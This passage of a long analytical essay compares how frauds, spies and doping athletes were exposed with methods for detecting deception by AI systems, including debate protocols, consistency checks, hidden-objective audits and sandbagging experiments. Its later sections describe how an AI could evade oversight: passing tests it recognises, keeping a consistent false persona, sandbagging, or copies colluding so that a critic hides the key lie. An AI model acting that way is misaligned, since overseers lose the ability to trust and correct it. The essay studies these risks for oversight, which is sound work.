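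The SEC's examiners usually did the opposite, taking a discrepancy to Madoff before they had independent records, so he could adjust his story to whatever they knew. Questioning a suspect before revealing the evidence does not help much if he refuses to answer, and he may keep his account vague if he suspects a trap.

### When a contradiction was enough

The table shows how much time passed in each case between the first documented contradiction and exposure. For Madoff, that period starts with Markopolos's calculation, though the SEC had reason to be suspicious in 1992.

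| Case | First documented contradiction | Who saw it | Time to exposure | What forced action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Madoff | Too few options for his strategy (2000) | An analyst at a competing firm | 8 years 7 months | He ran out of money and confessed |
| Fujii | Side effects too similar across trials (2000) | Other researchers | 12 years | A suspicious new paper, then a larger statistical analysis |
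| Wirecard | Accounts that did not add up (2015) | Journalists | 5 years 2 months | Banks denied holding the money |
| North Korea | Plutonium of several ages (1992) | IAEA inspectors | Under a year | The inspectors' own measurements |
| Volkswagen | Road emissions far above laboratory results (2014) | University researchers | About 16 months | Regulators repeated the tests and withheld approval |
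| Sanna and Smeesters | Results too similar for chance (2011) | Another psychologist | About a year | Further checks and university inquiries |

In every case, the deception was contradicted by something the deceiver didn't control or hadn't thought about. Madoff could print any statement he liked, but he couldn't put shares into the DTC's records. Volkswagen could prepare for a laboratory test because it knew what the test would look like, and Fujii could choose his numbers but didn't know how someone would later analyse them. Such evidence has to reach investigators independently of the deceiver. In 1992 the SEC got the DTC's records through Madoff, so they were no longer an independent check, and Wirecard's forged confirmations weren't exposed until someone asked the banks.

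Repeatable measurements also helped, because they left less room for argument about the accuser. BaFin could suspect journalists of working with people betting against Wirecard, but Volkswagen couldn't do much about a regulator that repeated the exhaust measurements.

But these two conditions don't explain why some cases took much longer than others. Anyone could repeat Markopolos's calculation from a newspaper or count the headaches in Fujii's published trials. Both cases lacked a checker with the authority to demand an answer and a reason to want one. Markopolos was determined but had no access to the trading records, and the SEC, which did, doubted his complaint from the start. The IAEA and California's regulator had both access and power, and were willing to use them.

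Regulators have reason to be cautious, because they receive many accusations and most odd-looking figures have innocent explanations. This is a good reason not to punish anyone because of a contradiction alone, but it doesn't do much to justify skipping a quick check. Suppose only one in 100 complaints as detailed as Markopolos's is true, and comparing a client's statements with the DTC's records takes two days. Checking every such complaint would take 200 days of work for each fraud found. Madoff's scheme, by comparison, had a claimed value of $65 billion when it collapsed.

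The six cases show that a visible contradiction can go unexposed for a decade, even when someone has found it, explained it and reported it to the right office. We can't tell from these cases how often a visible contradiction leads to exposure, because regulators may have other calculations like Markopolos's in their files that they never acted on.

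## Spies and athletes who passed repeated tests

The SEC examined Madoff only occasionally, mostly by asking him questions. Spies inside intelligence agencies and athletes who take banned drugs can face tests throughout their careers. They know roughly what the tests involve, and few people around them know the truth. If every test brings a new chance of making a mistake, a long enough series should catch almost all of them.

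### Ames and the polygraph

Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer, sold secrets to Moscow from April 1985 until the FBI arrested him in February 1994. He betrayed nearly all of the CIA's Soviet sources, and ten of them were executed. In that time he passed two polygraph tests, in which an examiner asks questions and looks for signs of stress in the person's breathing, pulse and sweating. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *An Assessment of the Aldrich H. Ames Espionage Case* (1994) describes both tests.

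During a polygraph test in May 1986, Ames reacted when the examiner asked whether a foreign service had tried to recruit him. He said his job involved recruiting Soviets and he worried they might approach him on his next posting, in Rome. The examiner accepted this, repeated the questions and passed him. In April 1991 he reacted to a question about hiding contacts with foreigners. After several hours the examiner gave up and told him to come back. Four days later, he showed no reaction with a different examiner. In 1993 the FBI studied the 1986 charts and concluded that the examiner had never resolved the first reaction and had missed others.

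The KGB had only told Ames to relax and hadn't trained him to beat the test. He said later that passing in 1986 made him more confident. Some former examiners blamed his passing on their colleagues' friendly manner, because a person who doesn't fear detection may not show the usual signs of stress. If they are right, each pass can make the next one easier.

Passing also made investigators less suspicious. In November 1989 a colleague reported that Ames had suddenly become rich, and that his wife's family, which he usually gave as the source of the money, was not wealthy. An investigator found that Ames had bought a $540,000 house with no sign of a mortgage, but then left for a two-month training course, and nobody took over. The investigator had recently spent a year on another officer who lived beyond their salary and struggled with polygraphs, and had found that the money came from a spouse's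 inheritance, so Ames's story wasn't absurd. In 1991 a CIA officer in Bogotá reported, on very little information, that the in-laws were well off. The CIA put the inquiry on hold after that report, a background check and Ames's second polygraph.

Those three checks weren't as independent as they looked. The polygraph examiners didn't have the results of the background check, and they avoided specific questions about Ames's spending so as not to alert him. None of the three checks compared his story with his bank records. When investigators did this in 1992, they found that the dates of many deposits matched those of his lunches with a Soviet diplomat. The CIA had approved the lunches, believing that Ames was trying to recruit the man.

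### Hanssen and Montes

Robert Hanssen, often mentioned alongside Ames, is weak evidence about repeated testing because the FBI hardly tested him. He was an FBI agent who spied for Moscow in three periods between 1979 and 2001. *A Review of the FBI's Performance* (2003), by the Department of Justice's Office of the Inspector General, reports that the bureau never gave him a polygraph or asked for a detailed statement of his finances. It reinvestigated his background once, in 1996, and left the warning signs unresolved. He put KGB cash into a savings account in his own name, a block from FBI headquarters. He also searched the FBI's computer system for his own name and address to see whether he was under investigation. The system could record such searches, but nobody looked at the records.

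In 1990 Hanssen's brother-in-law, also an FBI agent, told a supervisor that Hanssen's wife had found $5,000 in unexplained cash. The supervisor dismissed the report, and the FBI later spent years pursuing an innocent CIA officer for Hanssen's crimes. Hanssen had hidden his name even from the Russians, but late in 2000 the FBI received information that identified him. The journalist David Wise reported in *Spy* (2002) that a former Russian intelligence officer had sold the FBI the KGB's file on Hanssen for $7 million.

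Hanssen told investigators he "would never have done it" if he had thought the risk of detection was very great. Ames said he might not have started if he had known he would face a polygraph the next year. Both men had a motive to blame lax security, but they may be right that tests deter some people, and counts of the deceptions that tests catch leave out any they prevent.

Ana Montes was a much more careful spy than either man. She worked for Cuba from 1985 to 2001 while an analyst at the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA). The Department of Defense Office of the Inspector General's *Review of the Actions Taken to Deter, Detect and Investigate the Espionage* (2005) describes how she memorised secrets instead of taking documents home and looked up only subjects that her job could explain. Her motive was political, so colleagues had no sudden wealth to notice. She spent most of her working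 day on honest work and did it well enough to win awards.

Montes passed a polygraph and several background checks. In 1991 she admitted that she had lied about her past when she applied for the job. Reviewers had some doubts about her honesty but renewed her access because the lies were six years old. In 1996 a coworker reported that she might be working for Cuban intelligence. A DIA investigator interviewed her and some of the people she had dealt with, and their accounts supported hers.

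By 1998 American investigators were looking for an unidentified Cuban agent, and one of their clues was that the agent had visited the naval base at Guantánamo Bay. Scott Carmichael, the DIA investigator who had interviewed Montes, writes in *True Believer* (2007) that he recognised her name when he checked who had been there. The coworker's tip had failed in 1996, but it gave Carmichael a reason to remember her. A defence official told the Department of Defense Office of the Inspector General that "the only reason we caught her is because we got lucky".

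None of these three spies' discoveries began with a routine test. Hanssen and Montes had few or no accomplices at work, but a foreign government knew what each was doing, and that information reached the Americans. Ames's spying also had visible results. The sources he betrayed began disappearing within months, so the CIA knew early on that something was wrong, although it took years to accept that one of its own officers was responsible.

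### Spies who never got started

Famous spies are not typical. Taylor and Snow (1997), who collected data on American Cold War spies, note that several books cover Ames and other well-known traitors, while almost nothing has been written about many of the rest. *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig, 2017), a Defense Department study of 209 people who committed espionage or related offences, is a better guide to how long spies last.

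| How long they spied | Began 1947–79 | Began 1980–89 | Began 1990–2015 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caught before passing anything | 6 | 29 | 19 | 54 (26%) |
| Under 1 year | 14 | 10 | 14 | 38 (18%) |
| 1 to 4.9 years | 23 | 16 | 22 | 61 (29%) |
| 5 years or more | 25 | 19 | 12 | 56 (27%) |

Forty-four percent of the known spies failed at once or stopped within a year. Of the 117 who lasted at least a year, 56 went on for five or more, which implies about a 17 percent chance of stopping each year. As with workplace frauds, the risk is much higher early on than later, and a mix of clumsy and skilled people could again explain the difference. In the 1980s, many of the beginners were young enlisted men who tried to sell secrets and usually failed.

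These figures measure how long people spied, which can be much shorter than the time they stayed hidden. Robert Lipka, a clerk at the NSA, sold secrets in the mid-1960s, but the FBI didn't arrest him until 1996.

The share who spied for five years or more fell from 37 percent in the earliest group to 18 percent in the latest, which Herbig finds heartening. Part of that fall is only apparent, because someone who began in 2012 couldn't have reached five years by 2015, and the most successful spies of the 1990s and 2000s may still be undiscovered.

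Some lesser-known cases also came to light through the people who received the secrets. Hassan Abujihaad, an American sailor, leaked the planned movements of a group of warships to the people behind an extremist website in London. Police later raided the home of the site's founder and found the plan on a disk.

### Armstrong's negative tests

Karnofsky named the problem of telling honesty from better-hidden dishonesty after Lance Armstrong, who won the Tour de France every year from 1999 to 2005. Armstrong and his supporters often said that he had passed 500 or more drug tests. In its *Reasoned Decision* (2012), the US Anti-Doping Agency (USADA) argued that the real number was much lower. USADA itself had tested him fewer than 60 times, and the head of cycling's governing body had given a figure of about 215.

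Armstrong's record wasn't perfectly clean either. During the 1999 Tour, his urine contained traces of a banned steroid. According to USADA's witnesses, the team produced a backdated prescription for a skin cream, and cycling officials accepted it, much as Ames's examiner had accepted Ames's worries about Rome as an explanation.

Mostly, though, the tests couldn't detect what Armstrong was doing. One of his main drugs was EPO, a hormone that makes the body produce more red blood cells, and cycling had no test for it when he won in 1999 and 2000. Once a test existed, riders injected small doses into a vein at night so that the traces would be gone by morning. They also had transfusions of their own stored blood, which no test could detect directly. A teammate said that at the 1998 world championships, a team doctor smuggled a bag of saline past an official under his coat and used it to dilute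 Armstrong's blood before a test.

In 2005 the French newspaper *L'Équipe* reported that researchers had found EPO in Armstrong's stored samples from 1999. The laboratory had retested them for research, without the safeguards that a doping case requires, and he kept his titles. Testimony ended the deception. Floyd Landis, a former teammate who had lost his own Tour title for doping, accused Armstrong in 2010. Federal prosecutors investigated and dropped the case, but USADA then collected evidence from 26 people, including 11 former teammates. Armstrong did not contest the charges, and USADA banned him for life in August 2012. He confessed on television the following January.

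Armstrong's deception lasted 14 years, counting from 1998, the earliest year for which USADA cancelled his results. He was heavily tested, but his method also required the help of teammates, doctors and couriers, and many of them eventually talked.

### Asking athletes without identifying them

To find out how many athletes pass tests while doping, researchers need to ask them in a way that doesn't put them at risk. For *Doping in Two Elite Athletics Competitions Assessed by Randomized-Response Surveys* (2018), Ulrich and colleagues surveyed 2,167 athletes at the 2011 athletics world championships in South Korea and the 2011 Pan-Arab Games in Qatar.

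Each athlete thought of a birthday, such as a relative's, and kept it secret. If it fell in the first ten days of a month, the athlete answered a harmless question about whether the birthday was in the first half of the year. Otherwise, the question was whether the athlete had knowingly doped in the past 12 months. Nobody else could tell which question a "yes" answered.

About a third of the athletes should get the harmless question, and half of those should answer yes. If D is the share who have doped, the expected share of yes answers is:

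1/3 × 1/2 + 2/3 × D

If 46 percent say yes, D is about 44 percent, which was the estimate for the world championships, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 39 to 48 percent. The estimate for the Pan-Arab Games was 57 percent.

Some athletes may have ignored the instructions. If only 30 percent had really doped, about two-thirds of all the athletes surveyed would have had to answer at random to produce the world championships result, or 14 percent would have had to tick yes regardless of the truth. But a doping athlete who distrusted the researchers would be more likely to tick no, which would make the estimate too low.

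Drug tests at the same events found far less doping. Two of 440 tests at the world championships were positive (0.5 percent), as were 24 of 670 at the Pan-Arab Games (3.6 percent). If the tested athletes had doped as often as the survey suggests, the tests caught about 1 percent of the dopers at the first event and 6 percent at the second. This comparison slightly understates how well the tests work, because the survey covered a whole year and many dopers stop before a championship so that the drugs can clear.

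### What ninety tests are worth

A test that catches 5 percent of deceivers each time can still catch nearly all of them if it is repeated often and each result is independent of the others. A deceiver's chance of passing 90 such tests is 0.95 to the power of 90, or about 1 percent.

The same 5 percent can come from a very different situation, in which the test always catches one deceiver in twenty and never catches the others. Repeating it then achieves nothing. Most real tests probably fall somewhere in between:

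| How the first test comes to catch 5% | Caught after 1 test | After 10 tests | After 90 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every deceiver runs a 5% risk each time | 5% | 40% | 99% |
| One in ten is careless and runs a 41% risk; the rest run a 1% risk | 5% | 19% | 64% |
| The test always catches one in twenty and never the rest | 5% | 5% | 5% |

After one round of testing, nobody could tell these three cases apart. In the second and third, the tests' failures are correlated because whatever helped someone pass the first test also helps with the next. Before 2001, a rider on EPO could take any number of urine tests without being caught, because none of them tested for it. An AI model that recognises when it is being tested could pass repeated tests in the same way.

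Test results can also be correlated because of the people who run the tests. Ames's second polygraph relied on the same bodily signs as the first, and its result made investigators less inclined to look elsewhere. Two tests by people who haven't seen the earlier results may be more informative than ninety by people who trust them.

The number of tests Armstrong or Montes passed is a poor guide to how reassuring the results should have been. A second test adds most when it can't fail for the same reason as the first. Bank records were useful against Ames because his calm during a polygraph had no effect on them. They would have been nearly useless against Montes, who wasn't spying for money.

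### Comparing athletes with their own past

The biological passport, which cycling introduced in 2008, was an attempt to make repeated tests add up. Instead of looking for a drug, it looks for the drug's effects on the blood over months and years. Two of the main measurements are haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen, and the percentage of red blood cells that are newly made. When an athlete has recently stopped taking EPO or received extra blood, haemoglobin tends to be high while the share of new cells is low, because the body senses that it already has enough. One formula combines the two:

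score = haemoglobin (in grams per litre) − 60 × √(percentage of new cells)

Suppose a male cyclist usually has a haemoglobin level of 150 and 1 percent new cells, for a score of 90. Before a big race, he has a level of 160 and 0.4 percent new cells, for a score of 122. An older cycling rule stopped men from racing only if they scored above 133, so he would have passed. But if his previous ten scores were all between 80 and 100, the new one is outside his usual range. Software uses each athlete's past readings to calculate the range to expect, and experts then consider innocent explanations such as illness or training at altitude.

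This makes old negative tests useful, because every later reading has to be consistent with them. Diluting the blood with saline lowers the haemoglobin level but doesn't change the percentage of new cells, so dilution no longer hides everything. The passport is weaker against athletes who were already doping when it began, or who dope so steadily that their readings hardly change, because those readings can be consistent, like the stories of liars who rehearse.

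The passport has caught some athletes who had no positive drug test. In 2011 the Court of Arbitration for Sport ruled against two Italian cyclists based on their blood profiles. It upheld a ban on Pietro Caucchioli and imposed one on Franco Pellizotti, whom an Italian tribunal had cleared. USADA's case against Armstrong also used readings from his comeback in 2009 and 2010. An expert said that counts of new cells as low as his had less than a one-in-a-million chance of occurring naturally. Armstrong has always denied doping in those years, and cycling officials opened no case over the readings at the time.

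To look for doping that the athlete blood passport misses, Ashenden and colleagues gave ten volunteers small, frequent doses of EPO for up to 12 weeks. The passport software flagged none of them (*Current Markers of the Athlete Blood Passport Do Not Flag Microdose EPO Doping*, 2011).

How much the passport reduced doping is also unclear. Faiss and colleagues (2020) estimated from blood samples that 18 percent of endurance athletes at the athletics world championships were blood doping in 2011, and 15 percent in 2013, after the sport had adopted the passport. The difference is small enough to be due to chance. In 2019 German and Austrian police broke up a blood-doping ring that had served more than 20 athletes, mostly in skiing and cycling, which both used the passport. The investigation began after one of the ring's customers, the Austrian skier Johannes Dürr, described his own doping on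 television.

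## What changes when the deceiver is an AI

Police found the blood-doping ring because one of its customers talked. An AI that deceives its overseers may have no customer, teammate or foreign handler who knows the truth. Many human deceptions ended because people confide in each other, spend money, feel guilty and forget things. An AI may do none of this. But its overseers can copy it, return it to an earlier state and read everything it writes, which nobody could do to Madoff or Ames.

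### How human endings carry over to an AI

| Ending | What it depends on | Would it work on an AI? |
|---|---|---|
| Tip | Someone who notices and speaks up | Less often, if few people see its work |
| Audit | Records, and someone to check them | Yes, perhaps better than on people |
| Contradiction | Evidence the deceiver doesn't control | Yes, if the hidden aim changes something visible |
| Accident | Loose ends | Yes, but only by luck |
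| Confession | Guilt, pressure or a deal | Unclear, and it may depend on training |
| Collapse | Money running out, or a quarrel | Less often, since a hidden aim costs little to maintain |
| Voluntary disclosure | The secret no longer being needed | Perhaps only once it is too late to help |

An AI working alone has no accomplice who might regret taking part. If it works with copies of itself, they probably share its aim, so adding them may not bring the risk of betrayal that Machiavelli warned about. People who use its work can still notice that something is wrong, but there will be fewer of them wherever AI replaces staff. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) makes a related argument about people using AI to seize power. Until now, anyone planning a coup has needed soldiers and officials, who might refuse or talk, but obedient AI systems could take their place. Ordinary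 fraud could change in the same way. The hypothetical finance chief who booked fake sales would have had less to fear if software he controlled had counted the stock.

Unexplained spending is another clue that may disappear. In the ACFE survey, 39 percent of fraudsters lived beyond their means, the most common behavioural warning sign. An AI has no use for a house like the one Ames bought, so in this respect it is more like Montes, who spied out of conviction. If its aim required money or computing power, unexplained use of either would be a similar clue, but only once the AI began to acquire them.

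An AI that can reread its earlier statements before answering won't contradict itself through forgetfulness. But many AI systems start each conversation with no record of the last one. To keep up a lie across conversations, such a system would have to leave itself notes, which overseers might find, or work out the same lie again each time. Working it out again may not be hard, because the same model tends to reason in similar ways in the same situation.

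### The fraud figures without tips

A rough estimate from the ACFE's figures is that without tips, the median fraud would last about 21 months before discovery, up from 12. This assumes that every method of detection has a constant hazard rate and works independently of the others. Tips start 43 percent of discoveries, so they supply 43 percent of the total hazard. Removing them leaves 57 percent, and because the median is inversely proportional to the hazard, the new median is 12 ÷ 0.57 months.

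| Methods of detection that remain | Share of the original hazard | Median duration | Still hidden after three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of them | 100% | 12 months | 13% |
| All except tips from employees | 76% | 16 months | 20% |
| All except tips | 57% | 21 months | 31% |
| Only internal audit, management review, document examination and account reconciliation | 38% | 32 months | 45% |
| Those four, plus automated monitoring and surveillance at ten times their present strength | 88% | 14 months | 16% |

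Frauds at organisations without a formal reporting channel lasted a median of 17 months, close to the figure in the second row. This is only a partial check on these numbers, because people there could still report a fraud informally. The last row is speculative, but AI does make automated monitoring cheaper. Frauds lasted a median of 9 months at organisations that actively analysed their data for fraud, against 16 months elsewhere. The difference was similar for surprise audits, at 8 months against 16. Again, these organisations may simply have been better run.

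The real figure for an AI could be much higher. Tips may expose frauds that audits could rarely find, such as bribes that never appear in the accounts, and some audits begin with a hint from staff. An AI might also hide its deception better than the embezzlers in the survey, who were all caught.

It could also be much lower. Some frauds that ended with a tip would have come out soon anyway. An AI may also do far more work in a month than a person, and so have more chances to make a mistake. If exposure depends on the number of deceptive acts and an AI commits them 100 times as fast, 21 months shrinks to about six days, but the AI's speed makes no difference if it deceives anyone only once a year.

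### What overseers can do to an AI but not to a person

Police can surprise a suspect with a piece of evidence only once, because afterward he knows they have it. The overseers of an AI can save its state, question it, and then restore the saved state, which has no memory of the interview. They can also tell one copy about the evidence, keep it from another, and compare the answers. This would let them question the same AI thousands of times with the interview method that worked for police trainees, without the AI learning from earlier interviews.

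Overseers can also keep complete records of what an AI writes and does, and have other AIs read them. In the earlier example of random audits, an AI that sabotaged five of its 10,000 tasks had a 90 percent chance of escaping detection. An AI reader that examined all 10,000 and recognised each act of sabotage only half the time would cut that chance to about 3 percent. Checking human work this thoroughly would be too expensive. Someone still has to act on the results. The FBI's computer could record Hanssen's searches for his own name, but nobody checked for them.

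Finally, researchers can examine the numerical activity inside a model. Smith and colleagues point out, however, that researchers don't yet have the examples they need to test a deception detector based on this activity.

These advantages are large, so we can't assume that an AI's deception would last as long as a human's. But questioning a thousand copies may reveal no more than questioning one, because they could all give the same false answer for the same reason, just as a rider on an undetectable drug could pass any number of tests. And if an AI has worked honestly so far, complete records of its work will show only that, even if it plans to deceive people later.

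### Checking answers against each other

Questioning an AI thousands of times is useful only if someone can tell which answers are wrong, and on difficult questions the overseers may not know. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) suggests checking instead whether a model's answers are consistent with each other. In the paper's example, a model that gives Argentina a 50 percent chance of winning the 2026 football World Cup should give Argentina at least a 50 percent chance of getting through the group stage, because a team can't win the tournament otherwise.

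If the model gives Argentina a 50 percent chance of winning the tournament but a 40 percent chance of getting through the group stage, at least one of those numbers must be wrong, whatever happens in the tournament. At those prices, a trader could pay 40 cents for a bet that pays $1 if Argentina gets through, and sell for 50 cents a bet that pays $1 if Argentina wins the tournament. The trader would make at least 10 cents, because whenever the second bet pays out, so does the first. But the contradiction doesn't show which number is wrong.

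Fluri and his coauthors tried this on Leela Chess Zero, a chess program that plays far better than any person. They rotated or mirrored 200,000 positions without pawns, which doesn't change who should win. The program scores a position from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. Its score changed by more than 0.05 on 20 percent of the positions, and by more than 0.5 on about one in 1,100. GPT-4, a language model of the time, forecast that some sporting records would get worse in later years, although a record can only improve.

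Neither system was lying. If honest systems contradict themselves too, overseers who treat every contradiction as a sign of deceit will raise many false alarms. Fluri and colleagues suggest that consistency checks might also help expose lies, assuming it is easier to be consistent when telling the truth. Research on police interviews gives reason to doubt that assumption for people, since liars who rehearse can be as consistent as people telling the truth.

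As AI systems improve, they may also leave fewer contradictions for a casual observer to notice, but a determined checker could still find some. Leela made between a third and a seventh as many large errors of this kind when it searched eight times as many positions before giving a score. A computer search designed to find errors still turned up to nine times more of them than random testing did.

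An AI could also keep a false story consistent by answering every question about its aims as an honest, well-meaning assistant would. Its answers would then all describe one coherent character, so it wouldn't need to keep track of separate lies. Comparing the answers with each other wouldn't expose the deception, so overseers would need evidence that the AI doesn't control.

### Debate between two AIs

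A person looking for contradictions has to guess where to look. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed giving the search to a second AI. Two AIs each answer a question and then take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. One wins only if the other loses, so each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. The proposal depends on the claim that in a debate it is "harder to lie than to refute a lie".

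Counting prime numbers shows why this might be true. There are 82,025 primes up to 1,048,576, but suppose the first AI says there are 82,030. It must also say how many are in the lower half of the range and how many are in the upper half. These two numbers have to add up to 82,030, so at least one is false. The second AI points to a half with a false count, and the first must split that half in the same way. After 20 rounds the range contains a single number, and the judge only has to check whether it is prime.

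Debate is the best case for the view that lies collapse under their own contradictions. The employee who invented a trip to Leeds faced 231 possible checks, most of which her manager would never have made. In a debate, an opponent who knows the truth can go straight to the check that fails. Irving and his coauthors proved that, if both sides play perfectly, debate lets a judge with limited computing power settle a very wide class of mathematical problems, including many that the judge probably couldn't settle by checking a single AI's answer.

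They also say that experiments are needed to tell whether lying is harder in any particular setting. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked people about little-known scientific and technological topics, and arranged for about half of the participants to start with a false belief. After reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, 58 percent chose the correct statement, up from 41 percent before, though about four in ten still chose the false one. When a single AI argued for one answer, accuracy did not improve.

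Debate also needs evidence that the judge can see. Irving and colleagues point out that two AIs can't usefully debate the result of a coin toss if nobody reveals the coin. A hidden aim could pose the same problem if the only evidence of it is inside one AI, because the other AI could accuse it but couldn't show the judge any evidence.

### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

In the example of the primes, the second AI always knew which half of the range contained the error. Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* describes debates in which people argued about physics questions before human judges and the dishonest side made its errors hard to find.

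The researchers had fixed several other problems. For example, a dishonest debater could make a vague statement and decide later what it meant. Their solution for AIs is to save a copy of the debater when it makes the statement. The opponent can later question this copy, which has no record of which part of the argument is now in dispute. The copy must either commit to details, which may reveal the flaw, or risk contradicting what the debater says elsewhere.

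They could not fix what they call the obfuscated arguments problem. Their example is RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is not prime but whose factors are extremely hard to find. An honest debater can use a standard test to show that factors exist. The dishonest debater picks some number X and claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above it. At least one of these claims must be false, but the honest debater can't say which without knowing something about where the factors are. The dishonest debater doesn't know either, and can reply that the proof behind the standard test must contain a mistake somewhere.

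A judge might detect this trick, but Barnes and Christiano found similar arguments for every physics question they had been studying. The dishonest debater repeatedly chose supporting claims that sounded reasonable and had about a 50% chance of being true even if the main answer was wrong. Once the debater had made enough of these claims, some were probably false, and the debater could build on the false ones without knowing which they were.

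In an argument with 1,000 steps and one false step, a judge who checks 20 steps at random has a 2 percent chance of finding the false one. The judge can't reject all long arguments, because some true conclusions need them. Refuting this kind of lie is therefore at least as hard as telling it, even for an opponent who is as capable as the liar and knows the conclusion is false.

### An opponent who only gives probabilities

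*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) tries to solve this by giving the second AI an easier job than finding the false step. The first AI, the prover, breaks its claim into a few smaller claims, and the second, the estimator, estimates how likely each is to be true. The prover picks one and says whether the estimator's probability is too high or too low. The two AIs then examine that claim in the same way, and continue until they reach something a person can judge directly. The prover gains points when it is right about the direction of the estimator's error and loses points when it is wrong, and larger errors count for more.

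Suppose a simplified debate has one round and four smaller claims, one of which is false, though neither AI knows which. The estimator gives each claim a 75 percent chance of being true. The prover picks one and says the probability is too low. If the claim is true, which happens three times in four, the prover gains 25 points, the difference between 75 and 100. If it is false, the prover loses 75 points. On average the prover gains nothing (0.75 × 25 − 0.25 × 75 = 0), so it doesn't benefit from hiding a flaw so well that it can't find the flaw itself.

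The researchers proved that an estimator can do this in general with computing power comparable to the prover's. The computing power needed includes a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of smaller claims in each round. This factor is 4,096 for four claims but about a billion for ten, so the prover can make only a few claims per round.

An honest prover is guaranteed a way to win only under two assumptions. The first, which the paper calls provability, is that the prover can correctly answer every smaller claim that might come up. The second, stability, is that small doubts about the smaller claims don't add up to a large doubt about the conclusion. If two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, the majority still does even if a sixth of all the studies are flawed, so the argument is fairly stable. An argument in which 100 steps must all be true is much less stable, because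 a 1 percent doubt about each step could in the worst case make the argument worthless.

A dishonest prover loses on average even when the argument is unstable. The method therefore errs on the side of caution, rejecting some true conclusions. The original version of the main theorem defined stability incorrectly, and the researchers corrected the definition in a 2026 revision.

The theorem covers yes-or-no questions whose answer can be proved in a way that people could check piece by piece. It also assumes that they judge each piece correctly. It isn't clear that "does this AI have a hidden aim?" is such a question. The result is a good answer to the obfuscated arguments problem where its assumptions hold, but it doesn't show that debate can expose every deception by an AI.

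### Copies and other models as witnesses

All these methods use one AI to check another, and often the second is a copy of the first. When Scaevinus and Natalis gave different accounts of their conversation, each had to guess what the other would say. A copy of an AI can base its guess on what it would say itself, so agreement between two copies is weak evidence that they are telling the truth.

Copies can still be useful opponents if they have a reason to disagree. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Google model to solve mathematics problems, using a weaker model as the judge. When the model was trained alone, it learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted. When it also had to act as a critic and argue against its own solutions, the judge stayed accurate for much longer.

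The critic could deceive the judge too. In early experiments without a word limit, it wrote longer and longer criticisms and won almost every time, whether or not the solution was right, because the judge favoured length. Limiting criticisms to 150 words solved the problem. Kenton and colleagues think that debate training will probably teach AIs to exploit the judge unless developers impose a similar restriction. Their result is also little evidence of how a schemer would behave, since it might want its critic to lose. If both copies care more about a shared hidden aim than about winning the debate, the critic could attack ordinary mistakes and not mention the one important lie.

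Models from other developers are less likely to share a hidden aim, but they may share blind spots, so their mistakes could be correlated, as they are in repeated drug tests. Suppose each model misses 30 percent of lies. If their mistakes were independent, ten models together would miss almost none. But if 20 percent of lies exploit a weakness that all the models have, and only their other mistakes are independent, two models together miss 21 percent and ten still miss 20 percent.

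Carro's team found some evidence of this problem among AI judges. Panels of three to seven AIs were not significantly more accurate than single judges. When the judges on a panel were alike, those in the minority were more likely to give up a right answer than a wrong one, while on panels of different models they were more likely to give up a wrong one. Carro's team studied honest mistakes, so these results don't show whether different models would report each other's deception.

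According to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), a single independent critic can be enough to help a judge spot wrong answers. The study tested five pairs of a stronger model and a weaker judge on programming and logic problems. In three pairs, the critic helped, and nearly all of the benefit came from its first statement. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge at recognising wrong answers, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's statements instead of checking them.

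## How deception by AI systems has been found so far

Researchers can deliberately build a deceptive AI, give it to people who don't know what is wrong with it, and see whether they find out, which nobody can do with fraudsters or spies. The researchers know the truth in these experiments, but the deception is artificial. Since the summer of 2026, they have also been able to study well-documented real incidents in which AI systems did things their developers never intended, though it is often unclear whether the AI was deceiving anyone.

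### Experiments with a known answer

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a language model to exploit errors in the scoring systems that developers use to train such models, and not to reveal this aim. Four teams had three days to find out what was wrong with it. The three teams that could examine the model's internals and training data all found the hidden aim. The fourth, which could only send the model messages and read its replies, did not. The training data was especially useful because it contained documents about the errors the model had learned to exploit. Although a model can choose its answers, it can't edit its training data, just as Madoff couldn't edit the central records of who held which shares.

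The next experiment was harder because it included honest models as well as deceptive ones. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, ran with two other organisations. Sandbagging means doing badly on purpose, which could make a dangerous model look harmless. One team trained five models. Two did badly on certain tests unless the question came with a password. The password let the organisers measure what those models could really do. The other three were honest, but the team could give them odd habits, such as using double negatives, to confuse the investigators.

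| Stage | What the investigators could do | Time allowed | Models classified correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Read the models' answers, vary the questions, examine their internals | 160 person-hours | 1 of 5 |
| Second | Train the models further as well | 80 person-hours | 2 of 5 |

In the first stage, the investigators missed one of the two sandbaggers and accused all three honest models, whose odd habits looked suspicious. They judged only one of the five models correctly, and would have scored three by calling every model honest.

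Reading the answers worked badly partly because the sandbaggers had learned to imitate a real, weaker model. A person who fakes incompetence has to decide which questions to get wrong, and may miss easy ones while solving hard ones. The sandbaggers gave the wrong answers that a weaker model would give, so their mistakes were consistent with one another. This is direct evidence that an AI can keep up a false appearance without contradicting itself. However, the people who trained the models had designed the pretence for them, and a model that had to invent its own might do it less well.

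Detectors that read the models' internal activity did better and correctly flagged one sandbagger. But they also wrongly flagged honest models, partly because of the double negatives, and the investigators didn't know how far to trust the detectors.

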